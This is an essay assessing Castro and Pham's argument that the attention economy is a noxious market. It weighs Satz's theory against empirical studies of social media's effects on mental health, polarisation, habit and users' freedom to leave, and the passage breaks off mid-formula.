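# “Is the Attention Economy Noxious?” by Clinton Castro and Adam Pham

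## The paper and the theory of noxious markets behind it

In *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?* (2020), the philosophers Clinton Castro and Adam Pham argue that something is morally wrong with the market in which people exchange their attention for online media. They take the word "noxious" from the political philosopher Debra Satz, who applies it to markets that are "toxic to important human values" in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010). On their account, this market harms individuals and society, weakens people's ability to choose well, and exploits needs that people cannot set aside. They want governments to treat its products roughly as the United States has treated cigarettes. Castro wrote the paper at Florida International University and Pham at the California Institute of Technology. By March 2025, Castro was a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, according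 to The Bowdoin Orient's *Clinton Castro speaks on technology and the future of childrens’ autonomy* (2025).

### Two transactions

Castro and Pham use "new media" for interactive services that need some form of computing to run and whose consumers compensate the provider just by using them. Their examples are Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. The attention economy is the market in these services, and it consists of two kinds of transaction. Users give a company their attention in exchange for a service, such as a news feed or pictures of their friends. The company then auctions that attention to advertisers.

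Both happen in a single visit to YouTube. Someone opens the site and finds a handful of videos that software has picked for them at that moment. A flatmate who opened it separately would probably find a different handful. The viewer chooses a video and watches it, giving YouTube minutes of attention in return. Meanwhile, YouTube sells advertisers access to those minutes. The advertisements also depend on who is watching, so the flatmate would very likely see different ones during the same video. When the video ends, the site queues up another, and the flatmate would get a different one. On broadcast television, by contrast, households in one area get the same channels in the same order, and everyone who turns to a channel gets the same programme and advertisements.

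Castro and Pham trace the business of selling an audience to advertisers back to the *New York Sun* in the 1830s. The new element is feedback. Each session yields information about the viewer, which improves the next selection of videos and makes the viewer worth more to advertisers. Campbell, who borrows the YouTube example and calls the noxiousness argument persuasive, explains the incentive by noting that the better a platform predicts what a person will engage with, the more it can charge for that person's attention. *On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist* (Aylsworth and Castro 2022) gives a later, shorter definition that mentions only the exchange of attention for goods and services. It leaves out the advertisers, who give the company its motive for wanting more of the user's time.

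The user's side of the attention economy may not be a market. Satz writes in *What Do Markets Do?*, the opening chapter of her book, that a market requires enough voluntary exchanges for prices to coordinate what people do. The advertising auction plainly qualifies, but nobody posts a price in minutes for watching YouTube. Castro and Pham do not discuss this difference. It may not matter much, since the amount of advertising that viewers must sit through functions partly as a price.

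### Satz's four dimensions

Satz wants to explain why people who are happy with markets in general recoil from markets in particular things, such as kidneys, child labour or toxic waste. She proposes four dimensions on which any market can score higher or lower.

Two of them concern consequences. A market may do extreme harm to individuals, which for Satz means leaving their basic interests unmet. Following the economist Amartya Sen, she includes both welfare interests, in a person's overall good, and agency interests, in having a say over what affects that good. A clear example is a grain market where prices are so high that some people starve. A market may also do extreme harm to society, by undermining the conditions people need to deal with one another as equals.

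The other two concern a market's sources, meaning the condition in which people come to it. People may have very weak or highly asymmetric knowledge and agency. For example, a woman who has never been pregnant can hardly know what it will be like to hand over the child she has contracted to bear. Or one party may be extremely vulnerable, like a desperately poor person who sells an asset at a price that nobody with a decent alternative would accept.

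Vote selling shows how a single dimension can be enough to make a market noxious. Satz quotes the economist James Tobin's remark that a good second-year graduate student could prove, in a short examination paper, that trade in votes would benefit both sellers and buyers. Even if the proof holds, the poor would sell far more often than the rich, and political power would collect in a few hands. Satz returns to the case in *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets* (2023) and sets even that problem aside by assuming that every trader is fully informed and nobody has more market power than anybody else. She argues that vote sales would still distort the norm of one person, one vote, and that the sellers would be giving up something they do not fully own as individuals.

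Brouwer (2014), in *Discussing Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, explains how a competitive market in kidneys does badly on every criterion for a noxious market. Sellers typically do not know the long-term risks to their health, and they are likely to be destitute. Lenders could start to demand kidneys as collateral, making credit harder to get for anyone unwilling to pledge one. The poor would supply kidneys to the rich. For Satz (2008), in *The Moral Limits of Markets*, the strongest argument against the trade is that other people's freedom to sell reduces the options of those who never wanted to. Castro and Pham's charge of vulnerability is similar, because staying off a platform becomes harder once everyone else arranges their social life on it.

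Satz's four dimensions all reflect a concern with equality in how people relate to one another, rather than in their incomes. People interact as equals when they can make claims on one another without having to beg or push others around. Citizens of a democracy must also be equals in deliberating about the laws and making them. Her *Titanic* example illustrates this concern. As she tells it, passengers could buy tickets with or without a guaranteed place in a lifeboat. Even if all of them understood the risk and could easily afford first class, so that neither weak agency nor poverty was involved, she would not let people give up a lifeboat place by contract. Employers could otherwise make their staff travel on the cheapest ticket, and in an emergency somebody would have to push those people out of the boats.

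She adds that some markets shape the people who take part in them. Selling an apple does not make it worse, but markets in labour, education and media can make people too passive or servile for a society of equals.

The law should not necessarily forbid every noxious market, because a ban may be worse than the trade when judged by the same values. Kidney selling is illegal almost everywhere, as Satz observes in the 2023 essay, and a black market thrives. In *Debra Satz, Why Some Things Should not Be for Sale*, a review of the book, Fleurbaey gives the example of a child-labour ban that feeds underground child prostitution. Satz prefers remedies suited to the problem, such as better information where agency is weak, and redistribution or another source of supply where people are vulnerable. Satz would reserve prohibition for markets that no adjustment can make compatible with equal standing.

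### What Castro and Pham change

Castro and Pham derive the same four dimensions differently, starting from the two virtues that defenders of markets usually cite, optimality and freedom. Under perfect competition, trade tends in the long run towards a Pareto-optimal distribution, in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Markets also let people act voluntarily. But a Pareto-optimal market can still leave people destitute or, like a market in votes, damage democratic institutions. This gives the harm criterion. A choice can also fall short of being free because the chooser lacks knowledge, rationality or self-control, or has an urgent need and so is in no position to bargain. This gives the agency criterion.

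The derivation has the advantage of meeting the market's defenders on their own ground. It also alters the theory in three places.

Most of what Satz says about weak agency concerns information: people mistake the facts, cannot foresee their future preferences, or depend on others to transact for them. One of Castro and Pham's additions is people who cannot control themselves, such as addicts and young children. Their case against habit-forming design rests on this addition.

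A larger change is that equality almost disappears, leaving only a remark about the institutions people need to participate effectively in democracy. This creates a difficulty for the claim that new media harm society by polarising it, because two citizens can detest each other's politics and still have equal standing. Hicks (2013), in *Satz' Account of Noxious Markets*, points out that by harm to society Satz means harm to the relations among individuals, above all through hierarchy and servility. Evidence of polarisation does not show this kind of harm without further argument.

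Satz's own work provides the means of repair, however. She lists markets in information that omit relevant points of view on a pressing political issue among the markets that can trouble us even when they do no harm. This comes close to describing the filter bubble, and she treats it as a case of weak agency. In the 2023 essay, she says that media and news markets are among those that need special attention because of their effect on democracy, and that such effects can matter even where agency is strong and power is not badly skewed.

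Castro and Pham also use the word "engendering". Satz's source dimensions describe the state people are in when they arrive at the market, but Castro and Pham count weakened agency against a market whether the market reflects it or produces it. They are not quite consistent about this, since in the abstract of *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?* they mention only markets that reflect weakened agency or have their source in it.

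The extension fits the spirit of Satz's theory, though not its exact terms. She notes that a market can worsen the vulnerabilities people bring to it, as in a famine in Bangladesh, where the price of rice rose beyond what the poor could afford while richer households ate the rice that their tenants paid as rent. But she already classes the damage a market does to agency as an injury to agency interests, and so as a harm to individuals, which must be extreme to count. Placing that damage under the agency criterion lowers the threshold. It also risks counting compulsive use twice, once as a harm and again as a weakness.

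Castro and Pham's argument can work without this extension. People return to these services many times a day, and each visit is a new transaction. If yesterday's visits left a user with less self-control, that user enters today's with weak agency in the original sense. Castro and Pham also claim that designers play on biases users already have, such as the fear of missing out, and that claim does not require the extension either.

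### The logic of the argument

Put as briefly as possible, the argument runs:

1. A high enough score on any one of the four dimensions can make a market noxious.
2. The attention economy scores high on all four.
3. So the attention economy is noxious.

The second premise combines four claims, each of which might be enough to support the conclusion. If a critic showed that social media have little to do with teenage depression, the other three claims would remain. The argument does not require a market to fail both the harm criterion and the agency criterion. Summarising it that way makes it look far easier to refute than it is, because a critic would then need to rebut only one of the two. Refuting one claim may still change the remedy. Warnings might help people who do not understand a product, but they do little for people who understand it well and would lose too much by leaving.

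The "can" in the first premise matters too. Hicks reads the four dimensions as rough guidelines for refining intuitions, not as strictly necessary or sufficient conditions. Brouwer reports a sharper doubt from Claassen, who argued in a 2012 review of the book that weak agency and vulnerability make a market noxious only when they lead to extremely harmful outcomes. If Claassen is right, the agency criterion cannot support the conclusion alone, and the argument depends on the evidence of harm. Satz offers as counterexamples products aimed at young children, products that rely on deception, and fire sales forced by desperation. They are good ones, and the case of young children is uncomfortably close to social media. But, as Brouwer complains, she does not explain how to tell these cases from the many tolerable markets that share the same features.

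### How high is a high score?

That complaint also applies to the framework more generally. Some buyers of fast food do not understand what it will do to their health, yet few people call the market objectionable. Fleurbaey challenges even Satz's favourite example of an innocent market, the one for apples. Apples belong to the food market, where people can die of poisoning, cannot inspect what they buy, and, if they are poor, find the cheapest calories in the least healthy products. Every big consumer market will score above zero on every dimension. Satz concedes that she gives no numerical threshold and that people will weigh the dimensions differently. Robeyns (2012), in *Roth and Satz on repugnant/noxious markets*, approves of this reliance on judgement but worries that the judgements may reflect local norms or the outlook of whoever is judging. Saying that the attention economy "scores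 highly" could then express little more than the speaker's dismay at it.

The best reply appeals to equality. If the four dimensions are proxies for unequal relations, as Brouwer describes them, a market scores high enough to be noxious when it stops people from dealing with one another as equals. People can use evidence to judge whether a market does this, even without a numerical threshold. The vote market in the 2023 essay shows that this standard works, since one can say exactly which democratic norm the trade violates without scoring anything. Castro and Pham left the standard out, so they would have to restore it before giving this reply. They could do so with material already in their paper, perhaps by arguing that personalised feeds leave citizens without the common ground they need to deliberate together, or that users who do not know what a service is really for cannot bargain with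 its owner as equals.

Castro and Pham could also choose not to worry about exactly where "noxious" begins to apply, because it is not very important to their proposals for warning labels and limits on children's access. Fleurbaey concludes from the same observation about apples that a need for regulation may arise in every market, and governments do regulate food heavily.

Semrau (2024), in *Are Markets Amenable to Consequentialist Evaluation?*, raises a more radical objection, that no single market has consequences of its own. The sale of conflict diamonds leads to deaths only when the proceeds buy weapons in the arms market. Blaming the diamond market alone for the war is arbitrary, and blaming both markets counts the deaths twice. Imagining a market gone and measuring the difference doesn't isolate its effects either, because the remaining markets would change in response. Semrau thinks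 there is no fact about a single market's effects, not merely that such facts are hard to discover. Castro and Pham's case against the attention economy looks vulnerable to this objection, because part of their evidence of harm is that teenagers' mental health worsened as smartphones became common, and smartphones are sold in a different market.

Semrau does allow that interventions have consequences, because one can compare what follows if a government acts with what would follow if it did not. The harm claim can therefore be restated as the claim that regulating these services would leave people better off. That requires different evidence, since a finding that heavy users are unhappy does not show that any particular regulation would make them less so. The agency criterion also survives where it describes the condition in which people enter the market, but its "engendering" half does not,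 because that is a claim about what the market brings about.

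## Does the attention economy cause extreme harm?

Castro and Pham claim that new media cause anxiety, depression, loneliness, self-harm and suicide. Nearly all their evidence comes from *iGen*, a 2017 book by the psychologist Jean Twenge about Americans who grew up with smartphones. Twenge used large surveys in which young people were asked the same questions year after year. These are good surveys, and the dispute is over how to interpret the answers. In an appendix, Twenge (2017) reports that the surveys are nationally representative and that about 80% of the students approached answered one of them and 86% another.

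### What the surveys can show

Teenagers who spent three or more hours a day on electronic devices were 35% more likely to have at least one risk factor for suicide, such as having felt very sad and hopeless for two weeks or having made a suicide plan. A World Economic Forum article (2017) on the same research gives a difference of 71% between teenagers online for at least five hours a day and those online for one. Teenagers who used social media more also had more unhappiness, loneliness and depressive symptoms, while those who did more sport and exercise had less of all three. Castro and Pham write that exercise "decreased" these problems, but a survey cannot establish that, because depressed teenagers may stop going to practice.

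The 35% figure also covers more than the attention economy. Castro and Pham count six hours a day of "new media" for the average final-year school student, including two and a half hours of texting and one and a half hours of gaming. Texting a friend does not normally involve selling anyone's attention to an advertiser.

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed two of Twenge's surveys and a British one, covering 355,358 adolescents. After running the analysis in thousands of defensible ways, they concluded that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. The two results are compatible because teenagers differ in well-being for so many reasons that one factor can explain very little of the variation and still go with a noticeably higher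 risk among the heaviest users. Neither result shows whether the devices are the cause.

Twenge's other argument is about timing. Loneliness and depressive symptoms among American teenagers began to climb steeply around 2011, and smartphone ownership passed 50% in late 2012. A federal survey found 56% more diagnosable depression among teenagers in 2015 than in 2010. In her testimony to a Senate committee, *The impact of smartphones, social media, and school laptops*, Twenge (2026) adds that emergency admissions for self-harm quadrupled among girls aged 10 to 14. She takes this as proof that teenagers had not just become more willing to report symptoms. Admissions are better evidence than questionnaire answers, but hospitals also changed how they screened for and recorded self-harm during those years.

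Twenge calculates that 12,472 more Americans aged 10 to 19 would be alive if the suicide rate had stayed at its 2007 low. But most Americans did not have a smartphone until five years later, so her total includes deaths from any rise that came too early for widespread smartphone use to be the cause.

Castro and Pham mistakenly write that 95% of college students reported feeling depressed in 2016. In the survey concerned, *The American Freshman*, 11.9% of new students said they had "frequently" felt depressed in the past year (Eagan, Stolzenberg and colleagues 2017), up from 6.1% in 2009, according to Psychiatric News (2015). That is a 95% increase, which is how Twenge's book presents the number.

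Castro and Pham acknowledge that unhappiness might lead to phone use rather than the reverse, and they cite three "trials" against this possibility. Only Tromholt (2016) ran a trial in the usual sense. People randomly assigned to give up Facebook for a week became more satisfied with their lives and 55% less likely to feel stressed. Kross and colleagues (2013) texted college students five times a day and found that Facebook use predicted a later decline in mood, but a decline in mood did not predict later Facebook use. Shakya and Christakis (2017) followed a panel of American adults over three years and found similar trends. Tracking the order of events, as these last two studies did, helps rule out reverse causation but not a common cause, such as a quarrel that both leads someone to use Facebook and worsens their mood later that day. None of the three studied the teenagers whose distress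 the argument is about.

Castro and Pham allow an exception for older adults. They cite a study by Hutto and colleagues (2015) in which older people who used social media frequently felt less lonely and more satisfied with their social role. The study shows only a correlation, but Castro and Pham find the result intuitive because people's offline circles shrink with age, and older users already have steadier friendships and sense of who they are.

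### Paying people to leave

Experiments avoid the problem of common causes, and the largest is far bigger than any available in 2020. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They offered $150 to a random 27% of participants to stay off the platform for six weeks, and $25 to the rest to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone deactivated and had similar reasons to expect an effect. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

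Leaving Facebook improved their emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. The Facebook improvement would move a person from the middle of the distribution to just above the 52nd percentile. It is a little over a fifth of the average effect of a psychological intervention.

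This seems to count against the claim of extreme harm, but the experiment has an important limitation. Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three quarters of it that way. Much of that time went to services like TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. So Allcott and colleagues mostly compared one part of the attention economy with the rest of it, and did not measure what happens when somebody leaves the market.

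Trials of broader restrictions on social media tend to find larger effects. May, Malouff and Meynadier (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, combined 10 randomised trials with 1,491 participants. After adjusting for publication bias, they estimated that depression improved by 0.25 standard deviations (margin of error 0.10 to 0.41), about as much as with an average psychological intervention. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, looked at well-being more broadly and found a statistically significant but small and inconsistent benefit, which they called "only weak support" for restricting use. Twenge's testimony correctly cites both reviews as showing that cutting back improves mental health, but it doesn't mention how weak Burnell and colleagues considered their evidence.

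The length of the break may explain some of the disagreement. The psychologist Chris Ferguson combined 27 experiments in 2024 and concluded that they did not support a link between social media use and mental health. A critic's reanalysis, Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, sorted Ferguson's effect sizes by duration. People who stopped for one day felt worse, by 0.18 standard deviations. A week made almost no difference, and several weeks brought an improvement of 0.20. Something like withdrawal would produce this pattern, and averaging the three groups would hide it. However, the critic chose this split after seeing the data, and the five extra weeks in the study by Allcott and colleagues produced much less than 0.20.

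Participants in the small trials also know whether they have given up social media, and most have heard that quitting is supposed to do them good. These expectations could bias the results, and running more small trials would not fix that. I would therefore put more weight on the large experiment for the effect of quitting one platform, and treat 0.25 as a generous estimate for the effect of cutting back on all platforms.

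Hardly any of this research involved teenagers. Participants in the trials that Burnell and colleagues combined were 23 years old on average, according to Yaraloop's *What Happens When You Actually Quit Social Media?*, and Allcott and colleagues admitted nobody under 18. Twenge relies on a Danish trial by Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024), in which families drastically cut their children's leisure screen time for two weeks. These children had roughly half a standard deviation fewer emotional and behavioural difficulties than children in families that carried on as usual. This is a substantial effect in the right age group, but the trial covered only 89 families, and they cut back on screens of all kinds, including television.

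Another limitation of all these trials is that they remove one person or family from a network that everybody else still uses. If social media harm teenagers mainly by replacing the time they used to spend together, a teenager who quits alone gains little, because their friends are still at home on their phones. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, avoided this problem by using Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, when whole campuses joined at about the same time. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations. Yet Facebook had no news feed then, as Allcott and colleagues point out, so software that chose what to show each user cannot have been responsible.

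### Can a small average be an extreme harm?

An average effect of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that every user is slightly worse off, or that one user in twenty is worse off by 1.2 standard deviations while the other nineteen are unaffected. A harm of 1.2 standard deviations is more than four times the size of the benefit from an average psychological intervention. Satz's criterion concerns individuals whose basic interests go unmet, so a market could meet it in the second case even if most customers were content.

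Allcott and colleagues found some sign that the harm is concentrated in certain groups. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram brought an improvement of 0.111 standard deviations, and the estimate for every other group was less than half as large. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be replicated. They found no clear difference between heavy and light users, or between people who started out happy and unhappy. For Facebook, people over 35 benefited more than younger ones, which doesn't fit well with the idea that age protects people. None of these comparisons could reveal a badly affected minority of one in twenty, since each group would contain many unaffected people.

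A small effect can matter at the extremes even if it is spread evenly. Suppose that emotional state follows a bell curve and that the worst-off 10% of young women are in serious distress. If every young woman's emotional state improved by 0.111 standard deviations, the share in serious distress would fall to about 8.2%, eliminating nearly a fifth of the cases even though no individual had changed much. This calculation makes the big assumption that a self-reported mood score is a good proxy for serious distress. It also raises an awkward question for Satz's theory, since the market would have done each woman only a small harm, yet pushed some of them into serious distress.

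The evidence therefore suggests that particular platforms do modest harm on average, and probably more to some young women, but their effect on teenagers is uncertain. It does not support the unqualified claim that new media cause suicide, because none of these experiments measured suicide, and Castro and Pham infer the connection from survey answers and dates.

### Polarisation and the feed

The case for harm to society starts with how easily like-minded people find one another online. Castro and Pham argue that a service competing for attention will help them do so, because people stay longer where others share their interests. These groups then drift towards extremes. Personalisation also encloses each user in what the activist Eli Pariser calls a "filter bubble", and citizens lose the shared experience they need to deliberate together.

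Castro and Pham's examples fit the attention economy less well than their argument requires. In an experiment by Schkade and colleagues (2007), groups of liberals and groups of conservatives discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex marriage, and almost every group became more extreme. But the groups met in person, and the experiment shows only what happens once like-minded people are talking. It doesn't show whether a social media feed brings them together more than a church or a golf club does.

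The gunman who murdered some 50 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 had announced his plans on the message board 8chan, and the Poway synagogue attacker wrote that he had learned a lot there. 8chan's users chose their own boards, and no software selected posts for each of them to keep them on the site longer. The site is evidence of what an almost unmoderated forum can do. Castro and Pham also mention that Google Maps shows Crimea as Russian in Russia, Ukrainian in Ukraine and disputed in Britain. That is worrying for other reasons, but everyone within each country sees the same map.

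Talk radio is a more useful comparison. Until 1987, the fairness doctrine required broadcasters in the United States to cover controversial issues and air opposing views. After the country dropped it, political shows like Rush Limbaugh's flourished. They reacted to the news instead of reporting it, picked stories that suited their side, entertained, and constantly referred to one another. Listeners came to trust the hosts and distrust outsiders. These shows depended on advertising, as new media does, and Castro and Pham think this explains why the two are alike.

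Castro and Pham then argue that new media are worse than radio. A smartphone is harder to switch off than a radio because it sends notifications and may be needed for work. Websites can often track where their visitors have been, whereas radio stations cannot detect what their listeners were hearing a minute ago. Users also argue with one another directly, which makes it hard to walk away. These differences are real, but American radio had lived on advertising for decades before 1987, so advertising alone cannot have produced partisan shows. The change in regulation seems to have mattered at least as much, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to regulate new media.

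Castro and Pham's most relevant source is Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, who recalled that "watch time was the priority" in the company's recommendations. Researchers can change the feed to test whether such priorities polarise users.

Several teams did so on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in the same collaboration with Meta that produced the deactivation study. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that the median user got just over half of what they saw from like-minded sources. In an experiment with 23,377 users, they cut this material by about a third for three months. Eight measures of political attitudes, including dislike of the other party and ideological extremity, did not change detectably. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and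 behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first, in samples of more than 20,000 users on each platform. Users spent much less time on the platforms, so the ranking did hold their attention. But their polarisation did not change significantly, and they saw more material from untrustworthy sources.

Three months is short compared with a decade of use. Meta also had emergency measures against misinformation in place around the election, so the ordinary feed may have carried less misinformation than usual. Experiments in which people left a platform altogether have had mixed results. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) found that four weeks without Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections made people's political views less polarised but left them knowing less about the news. The much larger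 2020 experiment found no significant effect on polarisation.

Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did change people's attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Users who saw fewer of these posts warmed to the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and users who saw more cooled by a similar amount. The change was small, but it happened within ten days and without anyone leaving the platform. The researchers did not test whether ranking posts for engagement pushes hostile ones to the top.

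Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved to the ranked feed became more engaged and shifted towards conservative positions on several issues, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. They did not come to dislike the other party more. Moving people off the ranked feed did not reverse the shift, apparently because they kept following the conservative activists they had found through it.

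This may be a better argument for Castro and Pham than polarisation is. Satz is concerned with whether citizens can deliberate as equals, and a company that can move its users' opinions by adjusting a ranking has an influence over deliberation that no ordinary citizen has. This is a worry whichever way the opinions move, and whether or not the company intended it. But the measured shifts were modest, so they do not establish extreme harm. Experiments on a few thousand ordinary users are also far too small to detect an effect on terrorism, since only a handful of people become violent.

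The philosophers Browne and Watzl would not wait for these disputes to be settled before regulating the attention economy. Their main objection to it concerns people's autonomy, so they argue that the case for regulation need not, and arguably should not, rest on teenage mental health.

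## Do users of the attention economy choose freely?

Castro and Pham's own complaint about autonomy is that designers exploit weaknesses in people's self-control, and that even people with excellent self-control would often lose too much by leaving.

### One notification

Castro and Pham's main source on design is *Hooked* (2014), Nir Eyal's guide for developers who want to build habit-forming products. Eyal defines a habit as behaviour that a situation triggers with little or no conscious thought. His method, the Hooked Model, has four steps, and a single notification can take a user through all of them.

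A phone buzzes because somebody has commented on a photo. This trigger prompts the action of opening the app in the hope of something pleasant. The reward is variable, sometimes many likes and sometimes only a picture of an acquaintance's cat. Finally, the user replies or posts a new photo. Eyal calls this the investment, and it makes another round more likely because other people now have something new to respond to.

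Castro and Pham consider the variable reward the most powerful part. Eyal compares it to slot machines and lotteries, and writes that unpredictable rewards stir up desire while suppressing the parts of the brain associated with judgement. Sean Parker, Facebook's founding president, said in 2017 that the company had wanted to give users "a little dopamine hit" now and then so that they would post more, and that its founders had known they were "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology".

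This is good evidence of what designers intended, but weaker evidence that they succeeded. Eyal was promoting a method, and Parker was looking back on a company he had left years before. Eyal's statistic that the average user checks their phone more than 150 times a day shows that people use their phones a lot, but not that they can't help it. Unpredictable rewards alone aren't enough to make people compulsive, since a letterbox also delivers them and few people check theirs compulsively.

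### The case for a fair trade

A defender of the attention economy can argue that people open YouTube or Gmail because they expect to gain more than they give up, and that billions of them keep coming back. The economist William Rinehart estimated in 2021 that the average consumer values a year of Facebook at more than $4,500, while the large platforms earn between $5 and $200 a year from each user. If that is right, users get nearly all of the benefit, which suggests that they are not being exploited. Unlike readers of a printed newspaper, users who dislike advertisements can often pay for a version without them or install a blocker.

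The defender can also question how much power the designers have. Nudges tend to work less well in the real world than in the laboratory. Thomson and colleagues (2021) found no attentional bias in the social media users they tested. Attentional bias, in which cues related to a habit grab a person's attention, is a common marker of addiction.

Paying to remove advertisements does not necessarily remove notifications or autoplay. A person can also value a service highly while using it far more than they meant to. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to compare how much people use a service with how much they would have chosen in advance.

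### Paying for a lock on one's own phone

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment of this kind that they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook advertisements. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers used an economic definition of addiction, in which using a product now makes a person use it more later, and people fail to cut down when they had planned to.

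To test for habit, they paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Their use would have returned to its old level if the money alone had been holding it down.

To test self-control, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. The feature was optional, but 89% used it, and the group's phone use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants would pay $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks, which people who always stick to their plans would have no reason to do.

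The researchers then combined these results in a model, which implied that without self-control problems, people would use social media 48 minutes less a day, a 31% reduction. These problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song 2021), an earlier paper on the experiment, adds that people paid little attention to how habits form and were partly unaware of their self-control problems.

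These findings give both sides some support. About two thirds of use would remain if everyone had perfect self-control, and 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. Allcott and colleagues value the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $80 a year. That comes to $20.3 billion a year for the whole United States, whereas estimates of the benefit to users from a single platform start at $50 billion. But the loss is not trivial for people who spend more than an hour and a half a day on something they had planned not to do.

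The 31% estimate is also uncertain. Participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits. The total included web browsers, although people also use them to pay bills. But reweighting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate, and short videos have become much more popular since 2020. The experiment did not include anyone under 18.

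A bigger gap for Castro and Pham is that the experiment did not test the Hooked Model. Participants also reported too little self-control over exercise and saving for retirement, which no designer made tempting to put off. Allcott and colleagues suggest a useful test, on which a feature is addictive rather than merely engaging if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. They say researchers still have much of this work to do. Meanwhile, in March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages, in the first of thousands of pending lawsuits to reach trial. The verdict concerns one plaintiff, so it is weak evidence about the typical user.

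### Addiction or habit?

Castro and Pham call new media "extremely addictive by design", but Eyal's book promises to help developers form habits in users, and a habit need not be an addiction. The main diagnostic manual for psychiatrists in the United States recognises gambling disorder but not social media addiction, so it supports only the gambling half of the comparison between social media and slot machines.

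The difference matters because of a broader objection that much philosophical writing on the attention economy lacks a credible account of attention, self-control or addiction. Critics of the industry often write as if addiction were a brain disease that replaces choice with compulsion. Yet even people with serious drug problems respond to alternatives. Hart and colleagues (2000) found that offering cocaine users other rewards changed how much of the drug they took. An act can also involve both choice and compulsion. Somebody who opens Instagram at every bus stop may do so automatically, but the habit grew out of earlier, sensible decisions, perhaps because waiting is dull. The objection also applies to the theory that attention runs low with use, like fuel in a tank, and leaves people unable to resist distraction. Psychologists have come to doubt this theory.

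Castro and Pham are less exposed to this objection than some other critics. They never describe addiction as a brain disease, and they don't need the fuel tank model, only the premise that an hour spent on YouTube cannot be spent on anything else. However, they repeat Eyal's remarks about dopamine uncritically, and they list addicts alongside young children as people it is wrong to hold to their choices.

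Aagaard (2020), in *Beyond the rhetoric of tech addiction*, proposes discussing habits instead of addiction. Much of Castro and Pham's argument still holds if we speak of habits. A habit is not a defect in itself, since most people are glad that they brush their teeth without thinking. The argument depends on habits that people would rather not have and struggle to break, and the 2020 experiment found such habits. If people consume nearly a third of a product against their own plans, the market for it reflects weak self-control in a fairly ordinary sense.

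The suggestion that typical users are not responsible for their choices is not convincing. Participants cut their use by more than a third for $2.50 an hour, so they do not seem helpless. Smokers also respond to prices, however, so this does not show that nobody is addicted. The comparison with cigarettes also becomes weaker, and the charge that users do not choose freely becomes a matter of degree, serious for perhaps one adult user in eight and slight for many others.

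### The cost of leaving alone

Castro and Pham think that even a user who has read *Hooked* and has no trouble putting the phone down may be unable to stop using social media. Emily, a teenager whom Twenge interviewed, said that everyone makes plans on social media, and "If you don't, you might miss out". In 2015, 97% of American high school seniors used it. Adults organise weddings on Facebook, and in parts of Asia people do business over WeChat or WhatsApp. Castro and Pham conclude that people who know the dangers must use these products anyway "or face professional or social exclusion".

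Some of this evidence is weak. The fact that almost everybody uses a product doesn't show that it is compulsory, because almost everybody might also use a product they liked. Castro and Pham also quote a girl who says that Apple has "a monopoly on adolescence", but Apple sells iPhones for money, so her complaint is mostly about a market other than the attention economy.

To count as a vulnerability, though, a need must be urgent, as in Castro and Pham's example of sweatshop labour. Social exclusion sometimes comes close to that urgency. A tradesman whose customers all use WhatsApp may lose his income without it. A 14-year-old whose classmates arrange everything on Snapchat cannot easily find other classmates, and having friends at that age is plausibly a basic interest. But an adult who hears about a party a day late doesn't have an urgent need in any ordinary sense.

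The need to belong is also a better explanation of why people have accounts than of how long they spend on them. Replying to a wedding invitation takes a couple of minutes, so Castro and Pham have to return to habit to explain the rest of the time people spend there. They accept that their worry would not apply if services were more open about what they are for and let people opt out of the Hooked Model. So the two arguments work best together. People join because they need to, then stay longer than they want to because of how the service works.

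Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied the cost of leaving directly. Their central idea is that a person can be right to join a platform and still be worse off because it exists. Let u(1, X) be a person's well-being if they use the platform when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) their well-being if they don't. The usual measure of a free product's benefit is

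u(1, X) − u(0, X),

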